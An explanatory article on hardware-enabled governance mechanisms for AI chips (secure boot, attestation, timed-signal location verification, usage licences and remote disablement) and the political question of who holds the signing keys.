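# Who controls hardware-enabled governance mechanisms on AI chips

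## How a chip can be made to enforce a rule

A hardware-enabled governance mechanism is a function in an AI chip, its low-level software or its enclosure that reports on or restricts the chip's use to enforce a rule. Three such functions are the most common in proposals. Location verification provides evidence of where a chip is. A usage licence is a signed permission that expires, and without a valid one the chip slows down or stops. Remote disablement lets someone slow or stop a chip from a distance by sending a command or withholding the next licence.

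All three build on security features that chipmakers already include for other reasons, mainly secret keys and checks on software at start-up. Whoever holds the keys has power over every chip that accepts them, so who should hold them is a political question.

### AI chips and the few firms that make them

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a chip for drawing images. Researchers began using GPUs to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

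Training a frontier model, one near the limit of current capabilities, takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, performs at most roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one H100 would take about 3,000 years to reach that threshold. Developers therefore split the work across many chips connected by very fast links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale.

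Few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia leads in design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC leads in fabrication. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each step requires years of accumulated know-how and factories that cost billions of dollars. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips in the advanced size classes in 2023, and names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the dominant makers of advanced logic chips. Design is becoming somewhat less concentrated, as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have their own chip projects.

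This concentration is a large part of the appeal. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object from one of a few suppliers. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would not affect phones, cars or laptops. It would also reach most of the world's frontier AI through a handful of companies, which worries the critics.

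### Keys, signatures and firmware

A key pair is two large numbers that a computer generates together. The holder keeps one, the secret key, and gives the other, the public key, to anyone. To sign a message, the holder feeds the message and the secret key into a calculation that produces a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. The scheme is secure as long as nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key.

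A governed chip needs keys both to verify the orders it receives and to sign the statements it sends. It verifies orders with the public key of whoever is authorized to give them. The owner can read this key without being able to forge orders, since a public key cannot sign, but must not be able to replace it with another. The chip signs its statements with its own secret key, which must stay hidden even from the owner. Otherwise the owner could copy the key to another device and use that device to impersonate the chip.

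Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a piece of hardware. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. According to NIST, the US standards agency, many devices keep their factory firmware for life, but the firmware on AI chips can be updated after they are sold. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the H100's start-up by intercepting the traffic between the chip and its driver. They found that Nvidia ships the firmware for one of the chip's main internal controllers with ordinary driver releases. The maker can therefore change how a chip behaves long after selling it. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that some governance mechanisms may need only an update, without new silicon.

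### One chip from power-on to refusal

The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret key and checks firmware before it runs. Nothing checks the root of trust itself. Its code is fixed in the silicon, and the factory burns its key material into fuses, tiny links that a current can permanently change.

The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, an industry specification for data-centre equipment, describes the startup procedure, known as secure boot. When the power comes on, the fixed code runs first. It copies the first piece of firmware and the signer's public key into protected internal memory. It then computes a hash of the key, a short fingerprint that changes if the key differs at all, and compares it with the fingerprint in the fuses. If the two match, the code uses the key to check the firmware's signature. The firmware runs only if the signature is valid,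 and it then checks the next piece in the same way. If a check fails, the chip logs the failure and looks for a recovery copy, which has to pass the same test.

On an H100, the sequence runs through several small processors inside the GPU, each of which verifies the next. According to Nvidia's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and nothing can modify that firmware between loading and the next reset.

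A signature check alone does not stop an owner from reinstalling older firmware, because the old signature remains valid. If version 6 adds a rule that version 5 lacked, an owner who dislikes the rule could go back to version 5. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores a minimum version number in fuses, or in a counter that can only go up, and rejects anything older. The Open Compute Project makes such protection mandatory. For example, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* tells customers using its secure modes that once they install firmware 1.8.0 on a Hopper system (the H100's generation), the company does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

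Everything described so far exists in chips already on sale. A governance mechanism would add one more check at the end of the chain, such as a licence check. The firmware, which has itself been verified, would look for a licence, check its signature against a stored public key, and confirm that it belongs to that particular chip and has not expired. The firmware would throttle or halt the chip if any of these checks failed, and otherwise let it run at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secure boot is already an extreme version of this mechanism, since a chip without authentic firmware does not start at all.

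The extra check takes up little silicon. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which the circuit for verifying a licence needs about 40,000 transistors, on a chip that has 80 billion. A harder problem is that a signature method wired into the hardware is permanent. If cryptographers find a weakness in it, the hardware may have to be replaced. The designers of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open root of trust for data-centre chips, hedge against this by putting two signatures on each of the chip's identity certificates, one conventional and one meant to withstand quantum computers.

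In a design like this one, where firmware does the checking, whoever can sign new firmware can also take the check out.

### Proof for outsiders

Secure boot stops unauthorized firmware from running, but it doesn't let anyone outside the machine check what did run. Attestation does, using a signed statement from the chip about its identity, firmware or state. The chip records a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads. On request, it signs the collected hashes and sends them to a verifier, who may be remote.

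Gu and colleagues traced how attestation works on the H100. At manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 records. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, then queries an Nvidia service to learn whether the company has revoked any of them. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values, which also comes from Nvidia. A foreign government using this procedure would have to trust Nvidia at every step. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says more generally that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it".

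Chips are also limited in what they can attest to. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, notes that hardware can attest only to what it can meter, such as operations performed or hours of running time, and not to whether anyone was harmed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper, extends the protected environment to eight GPUs at a time, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Outsiders can also inspect only parts of the system. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers with its protections switched on, 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what most of these registers do.

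### The owner as adversary

Most chip security protects an owner's data from outsiders, but a governance mechanism has to withstand attacks by the owner, who has physical access to the chip and can take as long as necessary. Vendors of existing products do not promise this level of protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of Nvidia's protections, and Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

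O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several grades of defence. Tamper-resistant hardware puts an attack beyond the means of some attackers. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to a break-in, for instance by erasing its keys. Tamper-evident hardware may let an attack succeed, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that it happened. Tamper-proof hardware would defeat every relevant attacker, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee this.

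Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for international agreements, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear material. This seems right for a treaty whose members want to be seen to comply, but it works only if someone inspects the chips. Tamper evidence does little to deter a smuggler who never lets inspectors in.

### Familiar precedents

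*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives everyday examples of such mechanisms already in use. Hardware in Apple's iPhone blocks unauthorised applications and operating systems. Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres have not been tampered with. Intel sells server processors with some functions switched off, which customers can turn on by buying a licence through a programme called Intel On Demand.

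These cases differ in whom the lock serves. Google checks machines it owns, while Apple and Intel keep some control over machines they have sold. Customers accept this because they knew the terms or because they like what the lock does (for example, it makes a stolen iPhone worth less to a thief). CNAS also cites the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to listen in. It never caught on because of objections over privacy and security flaws. Makers of AI chips will face the same suspicion if they build in a function that a government controls.

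### What the mechanisms are for

The most immediate purpose is export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but CNAS found in 2024 that neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip after it left the country. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before the chips went to China. Periodic location checks, which time a chip's replies to distant servers, are meant to detect that kind of move.

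A second purpose is to verify agreements on AI development. Two states or companies might both prefer to limit some dangerous kind of training but race ahead anyway because each suspects the other of cheating. Reports that neither side can forge would give them less reason to race. The last purpose is to stop dangerous use directly by denying licences to people who would use large numbers of chips to develop, for example, biological weapons or tools for major cyberattacks.

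The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term engineering, while licences and off-switches that could withstand a determined state still need research. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread.

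### Whose signature

Who controls a chip's start-up sequence depends on whose public key is in the fuses, and industry practice differs on whose it should be. Nvidia's GPUs use Nvidia's key. The Open Compute Project says that manufacturers should keep no master unlock keys or back doors, and that a customer's keys should replace the manufacturer's or rank ahead of them. Caliptra, whose founding companies are AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, calls for both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware.

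A governance mechanism cannot fully adopt the Open Compute Project's approach, because an owner who could replace every key could also remove every rule. Another party must therefore hold at least one key that the owner cannot replace. *Resourced Authority* concludes that whoever holds the key that signs licences is the governing authority, regardless of who has that role under a law or treaty. That party might be the manufacturer, the government with jurisdiction over the manufacturer, or several states that each hold a share of the key. No one can judge whether such a mechanism is safe to build without knowing whose signature the chip will accept.

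## Location verification and what it reveals

Timed signals, an inspector's visit or a signed statement can provide evidence of a chip's location. Location verification requires less of the hardware than a usage licence does, because the chip only has to prove its identity when a server queries it.

Location verification uses timed signals to check a chip's location now and then, and it works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network. It differs from tracking, though people often call it that, because tracking follows an object continuously. US authorities have also tracked chips in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that they secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China.

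Region locking, or geofencing, goes further than location verification by disabling or slowing a chip whose location nobody can confirm. Verification alone leaves the chip running wherever it is, and much of the argument for verification depends on that difference.

### Timing a reply

A server at a known position, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's public key and measures how long the exchange took. If the landmark reused numbers, a device close to it could replay an old reply.

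Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Because they must go out and back, a round trip of t milliseconds means the chip is at most about 100 × t km from the landmark, so a reply after 10 ms puts it within about 1,000 km. This is only an upper limit, because a slow router can delay the reply from a nearby chip. Each landmark therefore gives a disc on the map, and the chip must lie where the discs overlap.

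One landmark is often enough to rule out a location. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore. If a chip sold to a Malaysian firm answers that landmark in 8 ms, it is not in Shenzhen. Ruling out a country is harder near its border. A landmark in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from the nearest point in China, can rule China out only if the reply arrives within about 1.4 ms.

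An owner who wants to falsify a chip's location can delay the reply to the landmark or send it by a long route, but this only makes the disc bigger. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, treats this as a built-in limit on attacks, since attackers can add delay but cannot remove it. An implausibly large disc is also a warning sign. However, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that private cables and fast interconnects can shorten the measured time and make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

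Whether an owner can make a chip appear closer than it is depends on how the verifier converts reply time into distance. No signal can travel faster than light, but ordinary internet traffic is much slower because cables bend and routers queue data. If a verifier assumes a typical speed of 100 km per millisecond to get a tighter estimate, it will place a chip with a 10 ms round-trip reply within 500 km. An owner with a straight private cable could produce the same reply time from 1,000 km away. To rule this out, the verifier has to assume the fastest speed physically possible. Signals in ordinary glass fibre are limited to about 200 km per millisecond, but a chain of radio links through the air can approach 300, so the safe radius for a 10 ms reply is about 1,500 km.

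Timing-based location checks assume that nobody has copied the chip's secret key, because they show only that something holding the key is near the landmark. If a smuggler copies the key into a cheap device in Malaysia, that device can answer promptly while the real chip works in Shenzhen. Without a copy, the device would have to forward every challenge to Shenzhen, and the extra delay would reveal the detour. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each GPU by its physical quirks instead of a key, and reports up to 100% correct re-identification, though only in small-scale tests.

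### Cost, and the H100 prototype

The best-known early proposal is *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. Later accounts of its cost estimate differ, but all the figures are small for a major chipmaker. Ansari reports less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance, with "several dozen" landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald give under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The annual figure is based on 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

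According to Transformer, the method has also worked on Nvidia's H100, in a demonstration that used Google cloud servers as landmarks. This suggests that a verifier could rent much of the network. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary". Neither they nor Transformer give its measured delays or its error in kilometres, which a regulator would most want to know before relying on it.

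### Other ways to find a chip

Satellite positioning, the obvious alternative, is far more precise outdoors, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of most data centres, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Cell-tower signals get indoors more easily, but fake towers exist, and the server would need a radio receiver. The verifier would also have to trust local phone companies, which answer to the local government.

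Having an inspector read serial numbers off the racks is the most precise way to verify where chips are, but it is also the most expensive, and inspectors can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly staged non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works, and suggest having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its key.

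They also discuss two cheaper substitutes for a visit. In a video inspection, staff carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives unpredictable instructions, partly to defeat AI-generated footage. In a return request, the regulator names a chip by serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship it to, say, a US embassy in the same country.

The cheapest method is a company attestation, in which a firm declares where its chips are. This is different from the cryptographic attestation that a chip performs, and its reliability depends on the firm's honesty and fear of penalties. A pending US bill, the Chip Security Act, would accept inspections, company attestations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

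| Method | Cost | Precision | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | Low per chip once landmarks exist | Usually a country or region | Landmark operators, and whoever protects the chip's key |
| Satellite positioning | Receiver and outdoor antenna at each site | Metres outdoors, often nothing indoors | The owner, who controls the antenna |
| Cell-tower signals | Receiver in each server | Hundreds of metres to kilometres | Local phone companies and the owner |
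| On-site inspection | High, mostly labour and travel | The exact rack | The inspectors, and the host who shows them round |
| Company attestation | Very low | A street address | The company |

None of these methods finds undeclared chips, and inspectors who check only what has been declared will miss the rest. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

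### The CSET assessment

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the options more systematically, by whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only timed signals and physical inspections passed. The other methods, including satellite positioning, video and mail-in inspections, were not secure enough.

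To choose between the two remaining methods, physical inspections and timed signals, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario. That is a strong result for a model, but running many scenarios does not correct a wrong assumption about how smugglers behave. Feldgoise told Tavenner that verification would deter some smuggling but that how much is "unknowable".

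CSET judges that a system of timed signals, with inspections to follow up leads, would have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. The system would help enforcement by generating those leads and making smuggling more expensive, but CSET considers its shortcomings significant and says they have had too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports one of them, a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. At the speed of signals in fibre, a 20-mile radius corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, so even that accuracy would require a landmark within about 20 miles of the chip.

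More basically, a chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese firm can also rent computing time in Malaysia instead of smuggling chips.

### A map of a country's compute

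Supporters say location verification data reveals very little. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Mulligan for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that a timed-signal system would reveal nothing about what happens inside the chip, "not even where exactly the chip is".

Location verification reveals little about a single chip, but much more about a whole country's chips, because each reply also identifies the chip that sent it. If 50,000 H100s answer from one region, anyone who reads the log can work out that these chips, at peak speed, could reach the old US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The log would also show the fleet growing, standing idle or dropping off the network. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre, but not how many chips of which model are running in it.

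Blurring the location in the log protects little if there is also a register of where each chip should be. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners. CSET wants a single entity to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, because otherwise nobody is responsible for noticing if it goes missing. The signals then only need to confirm an address that the register's holder already has. The combined records would be valuable to an intelligence service and could help in choosing targets during a war.

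*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for an open, tamper-resistant unit on AI chips, describes a less revealing design. The unit contacts the landmark itself, potentially without giving its identity, and works out its own location. It then issues only a signed statement that it is "in an allowable area". If the landmark does the timing instead, the unit can delay its replies as long as possible while still confirming that it is in the right region.

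Export enforcement would lose little from this, since an agency looking for smuggled chips mainly needs to know which ones failed the test, although it would have somewhat less help tracing where they went. A treaty that capped each country's computing power would be different, because the parties would want to know the totals. Export control doesn't require a detailed map of chip locations, so a government that insists on one should have to explain its purpose.

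### Who holds the clock

The chip's signature covers the random number, so it proves which key signed the response and that the response is fresh. It doesn't cover how long the exchange took, so everyone depends on the landmark's own record of the time. A landmark operator can make an honest owner look like a smuggler by reporting a falsely long delay, or hide a real smuggler by reporting a falsely short one. Avellar and Grunewald note that an adversary who took over a landmark could falsify the timings directly, without touching the network between the landmark and the chip.

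In the system Nvidia has been developing, the company reportedly runs the servers, which makes the seller of the chips responsible for discovering that its own customers have diverted them. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports be run by a third party certified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces export controls. This would address Nvidia's commercial interest, but it would do much less to reassure a foreign government worried about the US government, since a contractor that needs BIS certification has a strong reason to keep BIS happy.

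Several landmarks under different owners would address that worry better. A host country could run one itself, and a false reading from one operator would then stand out against the others. This works only if the operators are really independent and everyone can see the same measurements.

### When a chip fails to answer

A chip that does not respond to a location check may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off for maintenance, stored in a warehouse or behind a misconfigured firewall. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year without any smuggling.

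Somebody therefore has to decide how long a chip can go without reporting its location before anyone responds, and what the response should be. The mildest options are to question the owner or send an inspector. A harsher one is to cut off future supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026) covers a report that cloud providers in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A provider that loses this status keeps its chips, which still work, but may find it harder to get the next generation.

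Region locking would make the response automatic. The landmark would issue a signed, temporary confirmation that the chip is in a permitted place, and the chip's firmware would halt or slow the chip when the confirmation expired. An innocent owner would then lose computing time with every network fault. Near a border like Vietnam's, a congested line could lock out a chip that had never moved. Mulligan notes that secure geofencing may need more extensive changes to the chips. The Chip Security Act would not require geofencing, according to a clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, but that does not mean the Act would ban it.

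Location reporting can do harm even though it disables nothing. A report can lead to a raid, a fine or the loss of a supplier, and foreigners can learn from the accumulated reports how much computing power a country has.

Location reporting creates little new power to stop chips, because whoever signs a chip's firmware could already add a lock without any location check. Critics who treat a reporting function as a latent kill switch may therefore overstate the danger. Reporting does make it easier to use that power selectively. With a current list of which chips are in which country, someone who could disable chips remotely could stop those in one country and leave those in neighbouring countries running.

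## Usage licences and remote disablement

A usage licence makes the chip itself slow down or stop when its current permission runs out, whereas a location report has no effect until people act on it. The technique is usually called offline licensing, because the chip needs no live connection to the issuer. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and CNAS both described versions of it in January 2024, and later designs build on theirs.

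### From signature to shutdown

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed plan for existing chips. The regulator writes each licence as a small file and signs it with a secret key. The file identifies one chip, gives the licence a serial number and sets an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

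After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory. It checks the signature and the chip's identity, and confirms that the serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used, so that nobody can use a licence twice. It also rejects allowances that make no sense, such as negative numbers.

If the licence passes, the firmware records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot alter and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down while the chip works, and at zero the chip stops computing until it finds another licence.

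The licence can reach the chip by any route. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI development, points out that licensing works even on air-gapped chips, which have no outside network connection. People can carry requests out and renewals back. Petrie suggests that owners could email their chip numbers to the regulator.

Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because every AI chip can track them and they correspond closely to running time. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives, including arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, traffic between chips and electricity used. A limit on traffic between chips would mainly affect large training runs, whereas a limit on clock cycles would affect any use of the chip. Using several meters makes tampering harder because the firmware can check them against each other.

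An expired licence can slow a chip rather than stop it completely. In the RAND version, as Ansari describes it, a GPU whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its computing performance. This would severely limit training. At peak speed, 100,000 licensed H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, while the same chips without licences would need about three years. But the unlicensed chips would still have the combined power of 1,000 licensed ones, which is enough to run many existing models. A regulator worried about the use of a finished model would need the chips to stop working completely when their licences expire.

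### What firmware alone can do

Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and that a more robust version would take six months. In the best case, both new chips and chips already sold could have it within a year.

To enforce usage licences, a chip needs firmware verification, rollback protection and some permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has all three, but don't show how much of the permanent memory is free. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days on average. This also limits how fast a regulator could shut the chip down. A chip without such memory could instead generate a random number at each start-up and wait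 for the regulator to sign it.

Petrie acknowledges several weaknesses:

- **Physical attack.** An owner might tamper with the meter's wiring or the halting mechanism. Petrie expects this to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.
- **Flawed firmware.** If one signed release has a security hole, an owner who never installs a later one can exploit it indefinitely.
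- **Stockpiling.** An owner with ten unused one-week licences can keep working for ten weeks after the regulator stops issuing them. The regulator could demand signed proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before granting more.
- **Lost allowance.** Switching the chip off wipes whatever remains of the current licence, so honest owners pay for every restart.

Chips already sold are a further problem, because their owners have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring installation by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. These measures would not persuade a smuggler who already has the chips and expects no help from the maker.

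Petrie wants a regulator to decide who gets licences, because a chipmaker might grant them too easily to avoid bad publicity from refusing. But the regulator's public key is in firmware that the chipmaker signs, so the regulator's control depends on the chipmaker's cooperation.

### Moving the check into hardware

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. It could also require each chip to have its own current licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

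The requirement to run current firmware takes almost as much control from owners as the licence does. CNAS presents it as a security benefit because owners would have to install fixes for known flaws, but they would also have to accept any new restrictions in the same release.

CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years. It finds that current chips already have some of the necessary parts and considers physical protection the main technical challenge. It proposes starting with firmware licences on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely, then making the chips tamper-evident, and working towards tamper-proofing in later generations.

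*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip, so that an attacker has no single module to target. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip sends to the issuer, usually through the owner. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance and then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls, which makes the chip's results useless. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next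 to them. Petrie is mainly concerned with attacks by a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. Resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal.

The blocks store only the issuer's public key, so the chip holds no secret to steal. Petrie would also mix in blocks with other kinds of cryptography, or none, in case someone breaks the main method. In the version without cryptography, the block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits but would still need around a year of guessing to forge a licence, because the block accepts only one guess a second.

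In this design, the public key and the licence check are both in the wiring, so new firmware cannot remove them. The chipmaker might still be able to stop the chip with firmware that fails to pass licences on to the blocks, but it could no longer let the chip run without a licence from the issuer.

The wiring also makes the choice of issuer permanent. If a national regulator later agreed to hand its role to an international body, the new body would need the regulator's secret key and would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy. Otherwise it could license only new chips built with its own key.

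### What exists so far

In April 2026, Ansari classified hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari rated remote disablement even lower on political grounds, calling it speculative because many states would reject it as a threat to their sovereignty.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) tested a related idea on real hardware in November 2026. The test used a small FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, with an accelerator running a language model. A separate authority approved each job and gave it a sequence number. A gate in front of the accelerator held each job until the whole job had been checked, and accepted each approval only once. The gate let all 21,000 approved jobs through and blocked 14,700 others that were altered or repeated earlier jobs. Each check took about ten microseconds. One pass of the model takes 210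 jobs, so the checks added about two milliseconds per pass.

This is good evidence that hardware can enforce an outside party's approval with little overhead, but weak evidence that the hardware could withstand attacks by its owner, because El-Hadedy was protecting the accelerator from faulty or hostile software and excluded physical attacks. A reset also erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so the design depends on preventing an attacker from resetting the chip. An owner can always do this by switching the chip off and on, which Petrie's designs handle with permanent memory or a fresh random number.

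The usual commercial precedent for licensing has weakened. Intel On Demand let customers activate extra chip features permanently for a one-time fee or license them based on usage. *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's public code repository in November 2025 and took down most of its documents. Intel On Demand also covered only optional features, whereas a governance licence would control the whole chip.

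Location reporting is much further along than usage licences or remote disablement. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs must prove where the hardware is (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*).

### Stop commands and expiring licences

A stop command and an expiring licence can both disable a chip remotely, but a stop command does so only if someone sends it, while an expiring licence does so unless someone renews it.

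| What happens | Chip with a stop command | Chip with an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of the key wants the chip to stop | It stops at once if the command arrives | It stops when its current allowance and any stored licences run out |
| The network fails | It keeps running, and nobody can stop it until the network is back | It runs until its allowance is gone, then stops unless a licence arrives another way |
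| The holder of the key disappears | It runs indefinitely | It stops after its last licence |
| The owner cuts the connection | It runs indefinitely | It stops after its last licence |

The last row shows why designers favour licences. An owner who expects a stop command can block it by unplugging the network cable or filtering the traffic. Petrie argues in the 2025 paper that an "off" signal cannot be reliably sent to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A designer could make the chip halt after a week without contact from the server, but the weekly contact would then be equivalent to an expiring licence.

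Stop commands are still useful against owners who stay connected, such as a cloud company that wants to keep its customers. A chip could have both functions, with the command for a quick stop and the licence as a fallback if the owner disconnects.

Licences put honest owners at risk, because their chips stop if the issuer fails. To cope with network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. A power cut invalidates these licences, because every security block restarts at zero with a new random number that the old licence doesn't match. A data centre that lost its power and network in the same storm would stay down until someone carried the new numbers to the issuer and brought new licences back. The 2024 firmware design handles this better, because the chip can keep unused licences in its memory.

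Permanent loss of the issuer's secret key would be worse. If licensing were in firmware, the chipmaker could release an update containing a new issuer's public key, but if the key were built into the wiring, every chip that depended on it would become permanently unusable. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

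The two defaults also differ politically. Someone has to sign a stop command, which leaves evidence of who gave the order, but an issuer of licences can shut down a country's chips by not renewing them. A budget crisis or a deadlocked committee could also prevent renewal, and the owner might not be able to tell whether the shutdown was deliberate. A state that buys licensed chips therefore has to trust both the issuer's intentions and its ability to keep issuing licences.

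### Limits that need no remote key-holder

Some restrictions can be fixed at the factory, so they need no renewal and can't be tightened later. O'Gara and colleagues describe the main proposal, called the fixed set, in which the manufacturer assembles a group of chips, or pod, that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. According to Ansari, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has asked for comments on limiting data transfer between the pod and anything outside it to 1 gigabyte per second.

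Such a limit works because chips that train a model together must keep combining their results. For a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a full set of updates takes up about 20 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a single link that carries 1 gigabyte per second would take 20 seconds, compared with a small fraction of a second over the fast links inside a pod. If the chips exchange updates over the slower link at every training step, they will spend most of their time waiting.

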